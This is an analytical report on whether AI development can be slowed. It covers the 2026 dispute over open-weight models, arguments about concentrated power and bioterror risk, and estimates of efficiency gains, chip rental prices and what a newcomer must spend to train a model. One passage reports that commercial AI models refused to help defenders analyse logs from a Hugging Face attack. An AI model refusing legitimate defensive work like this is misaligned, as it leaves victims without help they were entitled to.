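The evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's recollection, and he has an interest in the conclusion. The effect is plausible for practices that a company would rather adopt than lose good candidates. OpenAI's quick promise of embedded evaluators also fits the pattern, though Altman was answering a public essay. A slowdown is harder to spread this way, because a rival that doesn't slow down may gain customers. The effect also depends on companies competing for the same people, which may not be true of a newcomer whose founders left another company because they disliked its safety rules.

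Amodei says a leading company has more influence over its rivals, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz bases his objection on this concession. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can set an example on safety, and that its rivals respond by copying some of its precautions but also by speeding up. Since he considers Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate", he thinks the copied precautions don't justify the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic could set the same example from second place, and Amodei agrees that the example would still have an effect, though a weaker one.

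It is hard to say which effect is larger, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI or Google would have moved without Anthropic. But Mowshowitz's point counts against the usual justification for staying in front. If a company can influence its rivals almost as well from a close second place, it can give up some of its lead without losing much influence.

### What would have to be true

This view assumes that frontier training will keep costing far more than a newcomer can raise, and that efficiency won't improve so fast that the leaders' larger budgets give them a lead of only a few months. It also assumes that the leaders will keep their secrets and weights to themselves, and that outsiders won't keep improving at full speed while the leaders hold back.

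For restraint to hold, the worst capabilities would also have to appear first in large general-purpose models, and the developers of those models would have to notice them in time for defences to be in place before the next developer caught up. The few companies that matter, including any in China, would have to keep to the agreement, either because a law binds them or because each expects the others to comply.

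## The view that capable models should spread freely

People who expect a slowdown to hold and people who expect it to fail mostly agree that the spread of frontier capability is a danger. Much of the technology industry thinks it would be more dangerous if that capability didn't spread. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it. People who favor spreading it have little reason to want a new company to slow down because Anthropic or OpenAI asks, and may think that complying would do harm.

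### The open letter and the startup petition

The dispute became public after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the US government might ban the most capable Chinese models, a move that could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Four days later, Jensen Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter from 25 companies and organisations, Fortune (2026) reported. The first signatories of the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Willison says in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that Microsoft shepherded the letter. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend,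 which left Anthropic as the only frontier company to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX.

The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, give startups and researchers more access to compute, and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful extraction from closed models. They did not mention pacing, so a company could sign and still want frontier development to slow, and Altman later took both positions.

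The startups made a narrower request in July, when nearly 200 of them urged President Trump, his commerce secretary and his science adviser not to cut off American access to Chinese open-weight models. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that the appeal came from the newly formed Little Tech Association, whose members argued that a ban would not stop the models spreading and would leave the market to a few very large companies. Suhail Doshi, who founded the startup Particle, predicted that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die". The association wanted targeted safeguards instead of a ban. A White House official called the reports of a ban "baseless speculation".

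### Power in a few hands

Huang's co-signatories worry that if much of the economy runs on a few closed models, a fault or a decision at one company will affect everyone who relies on it. Something like this happened in the summer, when US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. A business running downloaded weights on its own machines could have kept working.

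Zuckerberg's objection is more political. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted by the newsletter Boys Club, he wrote that treating "an extreme concentration of power" as the only safe path "seems dangerous". If he is right, an agreement among the frontier companies creates a new danger, because the people who decide how fast AI improves would also control the best versions of it. A newcomer that ignored them would be a check on their power. This is a serious argument even for someone who trusts today's chief executives, since nobody knows who will run those companies in ten years.

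But the same fear can make a race worse, because teams that fear a rival's success have more reason to cut precautions, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

It is also unclear how much open weights reduce the power of the largest companies, which can still run far more copies of any model. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander adds that people with an open model can use it but can't improve on it as a frontier laboratory would. He still thinks ownership matters because it frees people from a provider's rules, and he compares being bound by those rules to serfdom.

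Amodei also fears concentrated power, but in a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, he wrote that his main concern was an authoritarian government using superior AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He argued that this danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, because the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for an army. Supporters of open weights can share that fear, and even back the chip controls he wants, yet still object to a few American companies holding the best models.

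### Testing and defence by outsiders

A researcher who has a model's weights can run it as often as she likes, examine the numbers inside it as it works, and train it further to find abilities its developer trained it to hide. With a closed model, she normally sees only the answers, through an account the company can shut down. The signatories conclude that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety, as they think it was for software.

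Open-weight models resemble open-source software more in how faults are found than in how they are fixed. When someone finds a fault in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a correction and users install it. A fault in a model is spread across billions of numbers and usually takes more training to fix, and anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep it. Weights also don't reveal the data or code that produced them. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says open weights are progress but not enough, and the institute calls for fully open-source models. Embedded evaluators could give a few outsiders similar access to closed models without releasing anything, though the company or the government would choose them.

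The signatories argue that people defending computer systems need models about as capable as the attackers'. The July attack on Hugging Face is an example. Huxiu's *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (2026), a Chinese-language commentary, says that American commercial models refused to help analyse the attack logs because of their safety restrictions, and that a Chinese open model, GLM 5.2, did the work on local machines. The restrictions evidently did not distinguish victims from attackers. Closed developers could fix this by giving verified defenders a less restricted model, but every defender would then need the developers' approval, possibly in the middle of an attack.

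Amodei accepts that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but thinks it "at least as likely" that broad access helps attackers more. For example, a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus that could cause a pandemic, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass mandatory tests before release. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is fairly close to Amodei's position if a test result counts as a demonstration, but far from it if harm must happen first. The letter is unclear about which they meant.

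### Rules written by the leaders

The third argument is that safety rules burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose a law requires audits and paperwork costing $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.1 per cent of its revenue, while a startup with $10 million in revenue would pay all of it. The large company might welcome such a law even if the audits achieved nothing. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

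In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, argues that the frontier companies will inevitably help write any rules on frontier models because nobody else understands the technical details well enough. In his account, each incident then adds a rule, no rule is ever removed, and only large companies can afford the lawyers. Some proposals do give the leading companies a large role. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis suggested a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but might later become binding.

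EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, republished from The Conversation, applies the argument to the September proposals. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors from catching up, and a pause would give overstretched companies time to earn back what they have spent. Neither Gold nor this article estimates the cost of compliance, so the size of the effect is a guess.

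Lawmakers can also reduce the burden of testing. Amodei favours fully exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Much depends on where lawmakers set the threshold, as Sacks's complaint about cumulative compute showed. Mowshowitz complains in *AI #179 Part 2* that critics still object to a bill that would impose expensive restrictions on closed developers and none on open models. He adds that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model.

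### Gold's proposal

Gold wants a different law, which would require any company that offers a model to the public to release it as open weights the same day. Anthropic would publish Fable's weights and OpenAI would publish Astra's. Internal and research models would be exempt, and governments could still get access to unreleased ones.

He wrote on 12 September, the day of Amodei's first essay, that his law "would actually slow things down", unlike the rules Amodei had asked for. He argues that other regulation protects the leaders' position and profits, whereas his would require a real sacrifice from them and leave them nothing to evade. He does not explain how the sacrifice would slow research, but the obvious way is by reducing the money available for it. If any cloud company can serve a new model on the day it appears, the developer can't charge much more than the cost of running it,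 and has little left to pay for the next training run. Investors would expect this and invest less.

That might well slow the models that companies sell, but the exemption for internal models leaves a large gap. A developer could keep its best system private, use it to automate research, and sell the results rather than the model. Amodei's chief worry in September was AI doing AI research, which Gold's law would leave unrestricted or even encourage. The law would also give every follower, including developers abroad who need not publish anything in return, immediate access to the most capable public models.

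### Who gains from each position

Anthropic can charge high prices as long as customers cannot get the same capability elsewhere. Open models threaten those prices, so the company has a commercial reason to consider them dangerous. Companies that sell chips and cloud services have the opposite interest. Huxiu quotes Huang as saying that free AI is good for hardware, chips and data centres. The signatories include the chipmakers AMD and Intel, as well as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda, which rent out computing power.

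Thompson (2026) explains in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* why free weights are good business for these firms. Downloading a model saves the cost of research, but every answer still uses chips. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, while OpenAI charges $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Kimi reportedly uses many more tokens to reach an answer, and if it uses twice as many, the saving on output disappears. A startup that chooses the free model may therefore save less than expected, while the chip seller earns just as much. Startups have an interest too, which Doshi stated openly when he complained that without Chinese models "we're all going to have to spend money on Anthropic."

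Some companies and people have argued against their apparent interest. OpenAI and Google signed the letter although they mostly sell closed models. Signing may have been a small sacrifice, since a company can praise open models in general and keep its best one closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* notes that OpenAI approved its own open model, GPT-OSS, partly because it was weaker than GPT-5, which came out two days later. Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, although he concedes that a ban would protect companies like his from competition. But he supports curbs on chips and distillation, which would also hold his rivals back. The Open Source Initiative, which sells neither chips nor models, accepts in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that models should be released with more care but warns against restricting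 them.

A motive is a reason to give less weight to someone's word, but it is not evidence that the person is wrong. Suppose Anthropic would warn about open models with a probability of 90% if they were dangerous and 80% if they were not. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should raise their estimate of danger only to 53% on hearing the warning. The warning is very weak evidence of danger, but it doesn't make danger less likely. The same reasoning applies to Huang's assurance that openness is safe. People should give more weight to evidence that doesn't depend on trusting either of them, such as tests that others can repeat. The law firm Mishcon de Reya treats motive and accuracy separately in its review of Anthropic's position. It finds the company's concerns about cyberattacks credible and also says that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

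### Weights that nobody can recall

The most serious objection to free release is that it is permanent. A developer that publishes a dangerous model by mistake cannot take it back, whereas a government that restricts open models by mistake can lift the restriction later. Huang's letter concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

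Alexander, who calls himself neutral, has the best answer. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open one, which gives the world some warning of what open models will soon do. He also expects small harms to come before large ones, with AI making bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective. Most bioterrorists are so incompetent that the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He thinks a first AI-assisted attack that killed two people would be enough to make governments ban open models. Costly hacking would probably alarm them sooner.

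He acknowledges the main weakness, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the interval. If attempts occur at random once a year on average and the interval lasts six months, the chance of no warning is about 61%. At six attempts a year, it falls to 5%. He expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and the higher frequency would make a warning more likely.

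A ban imposed after an open model has caused harm also leaves that model in circulation and can stop only later releases. This is tolerable if each open model is slightly more capable than the last, but much less so if a single release takes open models from harmless to catastrophic.

Alexander's answer also depends on closed developers staying ahead of open ones. Gold's law would remove that lead, at least for models on sale, and anyone who wants open models at the frontier gives up the warning time it provides. The warning time would also shrink, possibly to nothing, if the closed companies paused for six months while open developers continued at full speed.

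The case for free release depends on facts that people can investigate. Open models would have to help defenders at least as much as attackers, including in biology, and the harm from a release would have to become apparent while it is still small. Supporters also assume that outsiders with the weights find and reduce dangers that embedded evaluators would miss, and that safety rules burden small companies heavily even when lawmakers exempt weaker models. The argument about power also depends on free weights letting newcomers compete with the leading companies, even though those companies own most of the chips.

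## What a capable model costs, and how fast that cost falls

A new company without chips has to rent or buy them, and the cost depends on what it wants to build. Matching another developer's existing capabilities gets cheaper every year, but training a frontier model has grown steadily more expensive for a decade. People who disagree about whether AI training is cheap or ruinously expensive are often talking about different models.

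For a fixed capability, the cost of the training compute after *t* years is roughly

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / (*a* × *h*)^*t*

where *C*₀ is today's cost. The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is *a*, so at *a* = 3 a developer needs a third as many operations next year for the same result. The yearly gain in compute per dollar is *h*. A company with a budget *B* has to wait until the cost has fallen to *B*. As with the lag between a leader and a follower, the wait in years is a ratio of logarithms:

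*t* = log(*C*₀/*B*) / log(*a* × *h*)

The formula covers only chips, not staff, data or failed experiments. It also assumes steady progress, although both gains have come in bursts. Most of the disagreement is about *a*.

### Estimates of the gain in efficiency

Researchers have estimated *a* in two main ways, which Anson Ho reviewed for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). One way is to fit an equation relating capability to training compute and release date, and use it to calculate how much less compute the same capability needs a year later. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 for language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed fell to about a third each year. Their estimate covered only pretraining, so it left out gains from better post-training. Ho also concedes that one of his papers assumed all developers have equally good methods at any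 given time, which could have made progress look up to nine times too fast.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by the length of the software tasks that an AI agent can complete half the time. They checked how task length grows with training compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share the same methods. They inferred that better methods contributed a factor of about 3.5 a year to the historical growth, though two families are limited evidence for that estimate.

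The other way is to pick a capability level and draw a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, did this for models released between 2023 and 2025. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) summarizes his work. Scher took training compute estimates from Epoch and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and drew a line for every fifth point on the index. On the median line, the compute required falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the lines gives 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

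The difference between 16 and 60 comes largely from the line fitted at a score of 45, which falls about 30,000-fold a year. It is that steep partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached that score with an enormous amount of compute and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less. Training did not become ten times more efficient in that week. Without that line, and with Scher's other weights unchanged, the average would be about 25. Each line is fitted to only three to eight models, so a single bad compute estimate can change its slope substantially.

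Scher doesn't rely on either figure alone. His own forecast for the following year was a 20-fold gain, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | about 3.5× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, fitted equation | 6× | 2–50× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, lines through models | 10× | 2–400× (all lines) |
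| Scher, 2025, median line | 16× | |
| Scher, 2025, weighted average | 57× | |
| Scher's forecast | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated how quickly the price of running a model falls. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, or about three after they removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. The lower figure is often cited as if it confirmed the lowest of the estimates above, but the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that it measures something different. It helps a company estimate what it will cost to serve customers, but it doesn't show how quickly the company can afford to train a model.

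### Objections to the high estimates

Developers now train for the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Scher's index also gives weight to agent tasks, which hardly anyone trained for in 2023. Older models therefore compare worse with newer ones than they would in ordinary use, which inflates *a*. Ho would lower the estimates only slightly for this reason, because models that do well on benchmarks also tend to improve elsewhere.

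Reasoning training is harder to allow for. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, so a small model can match a larger one by using more compute each time it runs. Scher counted only training compute and used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher, which implies that training efficiency grew more than 40-fold a year. But the newer model uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run.

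This matters much more to a start-up with a million users than to someone who wants one dangerous answer. Scher cites a study in which AI models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and at that price a few extra minutes of reasoning would deter nobody.

Alibaba also trained the smaller Qwen3 models partly by distillation from larger ones, and the count excludes the compute that went into the larger models. Distillation can save a lot of compute. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance for about 3% of the training compute. A newcomer can benefit from these savings as long as it has access to a suitable teacher.

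### Gains that depend on scale

In a second paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues raised a deeper problem, which is that the efficiency gained from a new design can depend on how much computation is used. They ran a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, against the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, the advantage would exceed 20,000 times. Most of this came from two changes, the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

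The Transformer's efficiency advantage grows with scale. If developers had switched to it in 2018, then invented nothing but kept making their models larger, a researcher using the usual methods would still have recorded rising efficiency every year. Byrnes thinks this explains most of the threefold figure. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the better balance of size and data, changes to the core training method have yielded less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

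This puts a newcomer with little money at a disadvantage. It is trying to reach an old capability with less compute than the original developer used, and gains that grow with scale are smaller in a smaller training run.

The extrapolation is a weak point, since Gundlach's team ran nothing larger than 10¹⁸ operations. Scale also can't explain why models kept improving over a period when training compute grew slowly. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Ho thinks better data more likely explains those improvements. If he is right, the formula also understates what a newcomer would need, because *C* excludes the billions that leading developers spend on data. A company without that data would need more compute than the trend implies, or would have to pay for the data as well.

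Byrnes also questions Amodei's guess that training becomes about four times more efficient each year. Over seven years that would be a factor of 16,000, which he finds implausible for algorithms alone. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60% of the time, then buys more and finds that the larger cluster is busy only 40% of the time. If its engineers get that back to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, although they have only restored the earlier rate. Anyone who multiplies that gain by the growth in hardware counts it twice, which is an easy mistake to make with the cost formula because it multiplies *a* by *h*. Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

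Byrnes's best evidence is a training run that anyone can repeat. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, later wrote nanochat, a small public program that trains a model to match GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The training takes three hours on eight rented chips and costs $73. The cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year, for algorithms, data and hardware together. Byrnes attributes roughly a sixfold fall to cheaper hardware, which leaves *a* at only about 1.9.

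GPT-2 was tiny by today's standards, so nanochat doesn't capture gains that appear only at larger scale. It also provides little evidence about post-training, where Ho estimates that the first reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on some benchmarks. Still, the nanochat result is hard to reconcile with a lasting trend of 60 times a year.

Ho's best guess of about ten times a year seems the most reasonable single figure. Three is probably too low for recent models because it leaves out post-training, and 60 depends too much on one steep line. A newcomer without good data or a strong teacher model could easily be closer to three.

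### What chips cost in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the performance each dollar buys in AI chips, adjusted for inflation, grew about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. That would make *h* about 1.5. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

This figure makes computing power look cheaper than it is for a small company. It uses the peak speed on the specification sheet, and it prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers. It also stops at the end of 2025, just before the market changed direction.

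A company that plans to train one or two models will usually rent chips. The standard chip for comparison is Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, lists one-year H100 contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 per chip-hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. By April 2026 the price had risen to between $2.10 and $2.70, about the same as in the spring of 2024.

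Old chips normally get cheaper when better ones arrive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains why the H100 did not. Agents that write software and work for hours at a time used up the spare capacity, and open-weight models added to the demand. The price of memory also rose several-fold in a year. Memory makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new clusters, which made the shortage worse.

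Buyers with enough money could not always get chips. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 of the older chips in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. The large AI developers sign four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips at a time, and they were renewing the contracts on their old clusters instead of giving them up. A start-up that wanted 3,000 chips for three months would have been an unattractive customer.

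GPU rental prices stayed high through the autumn, although measures of them differ. The Korean-language report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives $3.28 an hour for an H100 in early September, up 22% in a month. By mid-October, an index of transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026). On 28 November, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the H100 at $2.95 and the Blackwell B200 and B300 at $9.52 and $10.85.

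Renting a newer chip does not solve the problem. A B200 performs roughly 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, but costs 3.2 times as much to rent at the November prices. The four-year-old H100 was therefore cheaper for some training jobs, as SemiAnalysis had also found in the spring.

The longer trend is similar. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks advertised prices at 75 providers. The median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Only chips from before 2020 became cheaper. Some of the rise in the newest group is probably due to month-to-month changes in which providers and chip models were included.

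In late 2026, compute was cheaper per operation than at the start of 2023 but more expensive than a year earlier. At $2.95 an hour, the 10²⁵-operation training run costs about $20 million, compared with the $14 million it would cost at $2 an hour, and a run of 10²⁷ operations costs about $2 billion.

The shortage may last. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. It calls the comparison difficult, but if demand is growing that much faster than supply, a company planning a training run for 2027 shouldn't count on lower rents.

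### How long a newcomer would wait

Suppose the training compute for some capability costs $100 million today and a newcomer has $5 million, so the cost has to fall twentyfold. The table shows the wait in months under three assumptions about chips. In the first, *h* is 1.49, as in Epoch's purchase data. In the second, rents stay flat for a given amount of computing. In the third, they rise by 40% a year. This is a pessimistic case, although H100 contracts rose by nearly 40% in just the five months to March 2026.

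| Yearly gain in efficiency (*a*) | Chips improve 49% a year | Flat rents | Rents rise 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 52 | 101 |
| 3 | 24 | 33 | 47 |
| 10 | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| 16 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| 60 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

If methods improve quickly, chip prices have little effect on the wait. At *a* = 10, a complete halt in hardware progress lengthens it by just over two months. At *a* = 3, the halt adds nine months, and rising rents add another fourteen. The prediction that cheap compute will produce many new AI companies therefore depends mainly on better methods and data, unless those are improving slowly, in which case the companies will take years to appear.

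The nanochat figure of 2.5 times a year for everything together gives a wait of a little over three years.

Anthropic postponed its pretraining by six weeks. By the same arithmetic, if rents stay flat, matching an existing capability becomes about 12% cheaper over that period if *a* is 3 and 23% cheaper if *a* is 10. This assumes outsiders keep improving their methods at the usual rate while Anthropic waits.

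Five million dollars also covers only chip time. At $2.95 per chip-hour, it pays for about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations if nothing goes wrong.

### What the frontier costs

The cost of training frontier models, by contrast, has risen. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It counts the electricity each training run used and the value the chips lost during the run. On this measure, the cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most expensive at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million.

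Those figures understate the money a new company would have needed, because they count only the small part of the cluster's value used up in training, and a developer needs the whole cluster to start. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the cost of the run. Renting avoids the purchase, but training cost estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average, and a start-up in 2026 had to find someone willing to rent to it.

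Salaries and shares for research staff were also a large expense, making up between 29% and 49% of development costs for the four models the researchers examined in detail. Energy made up only 2% to 6%. A company can save a lot if good engineers will work for shares that may turn out to be worthless, but finding cheap electricity won't save it much.

In 2024 Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, which looks about right. The frontier run of 10²⁷ operations that Sacks described would cost about $2 billion at November's rental prices. Owning the hardware usually costs about half as much as renting it, which brings the estimate down to $1 billion. But Sacks gave only a round number, so the agreement may be partly luck.

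The companies' total spending on compute has grown faster than the cost of a single training run. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Much of this money goes to serving customers, an expense that a newcomer with few customers can avoid at first. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference.

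The next clusters will be larger still. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and fit out, and the leading companies plan to spend tens to hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure, mostly with outside money. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with it. Lenders agreed to much of that debt before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026. They might back a newcomer in the hope of similar growth, but Anthropic already had billions in revenue to show them.

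Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s around the end of 2025. The 3,000 chips in the smaller training run above would be less than 0.2% of that. A company with that many chips can build models that trail the frontier, because matching older models gets less expensive over time, but it can't afford enough computing power to catch up.

### Final runs and experiments

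Estimates of training cost usually cover only the final training run. But OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and the final runs of its released models accounted for only 9.6% of that, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest went on experiments, machine-written training data, basic research and unreleased models.

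The leaders pay to find out which ideas fail, and a newcomer that knows what worked might skip most of that expense. In the extreme case, it could copy $5 billion of OpenAI's research for about $500 million, and the cost formula would then apply to the $500 million.

It could equally mean that the price of the final run understates what newcomers must spend. If a company can't learn how the leaders did it, the final run is perhaps a tenth of its total spending. Suppose the $5 million in the earlier example has to cover all the newcomer's research compute, leaving only a tenth for the final run. With flat rents and *a* = 10, its wait grows by a year, from 16 months to 28.

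Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, provide some evidence on which is nearer the truth. Both had to disclose their research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. If followers can skip the experiments, final runs should make up most of their spending on research compute. Denain and Wu put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Both companies were well behind OpenAI and spent far less, yet they also spent most of their research compute budget on things other than final runs.

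MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers save on experiments, but it depends heavily on the company's video model, Hailuo. Leaving out Hailuo's training runs lowers the share to about 12%, which is a lower limit because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The newcomer in the example would wait about 23 months with MiniMax's share and about 26 months with Z.ai's.

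These percentages are rough. Denain and Wu had to assume rental prices and how efficiently the companies used their chips, and for some models they had to estimate the training compute as well. They also counted dollars instead of operations. Experiments waste more chip time than a carefully planned final run, so their share of the computing is probably smaller than their share of the spending. A follower's research budget may also include experiments for its next model, or the cost of generating data with someone else's model.

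Even so, the filings make the extreme case look unlikely. A newcomer with capable staff can probably avoid some of the leaders' mistakes, but both followers with public accounts still spent several times as much on other research compute as on final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that the total compute for developing a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. The later figures, which also include basic research and work on future models, range from about 4 to 10 times.

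### Data that would narrow the estimates

The largest gap in the evidence is about post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it, so nobody can measure how quickly it is becoming more efficient. A few leading companies could largely fill this gap by releasing figures for models they no longer sell.

Outsiders could run larger experiments. Gundlach's team stopped at 10¹⁸ operations mainly because it lacked compute. At November's rental prices, a run ten thousand times larger would cost about $20,000 if the chips worked at normal efficiency, so a $1 million grant would pay for dozens of comparisons between old and new methods. Ho also wants larger experiments of this kind. If the gains from new methods shrink as sharply in small runs as Gundlach's results imply, newcomers with a few million dollars are further from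 affording current capabilities than the trend lines suggest.

A cheaper test is to check Scher's forecast. In September 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 66 on the Artificial Analysis index after roughly 3.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³, a twentieth as many, and gave an 80% interval extending a factor of ten in each direction. Anyone scoring the forecast should use the same version of the index and record how much computation each model needs to answer the questions, because a model that takes less computation to train may take more to run.

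Denain and Wu hope for better accounts of the split between experiments and final runs when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public. Those accounts would still describe leading companies, though. The most useful document for estimating a newcomer's costs would be the complete budget of a young company that recently trained a strong model from scratch, including failed runs and the price it actually paid for its chips.

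## How long new companies have taken to build capable models

Arcee, a San Francisco company of about 30 people, has published a rough total for such a budget. In January 2026 it released an open-weight model called Trinity Large. According to Arcee, as quoted by the newsletter and podcast Interconnects, the whole effort took six months and cost $20 million, including salaries, data and three smaller models. Elon Musk's xAI raised billions and took almost two years to produce a model that could compete with the best. The two companies were building very different things, so neither figure alone shows how long a newcomer needs.

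### Dates for seven companies

| Company | Founded | Money raised | First own model | Months | First model near the frontier | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | about $12 billion by the end of 2024 | Grok-1, November 2023 | 8 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | about $1.3 billion by August 2024 | first Kimi model, October 2023 | 7 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 40 |
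| Mistral | April 2023 | about €490 million by the end of 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 5 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 10 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | funded by its parent, a hedge fund | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 | 4 | R1, January 2025 | 18 |
| Arcee | 2023 | just under $50 million | AFM-4.5B, July 2025 | about 24 | none | |
| Reflection | March 2024 | over $2 billion by October 2025 | Beam, October 2026 | 31 | none yet | |
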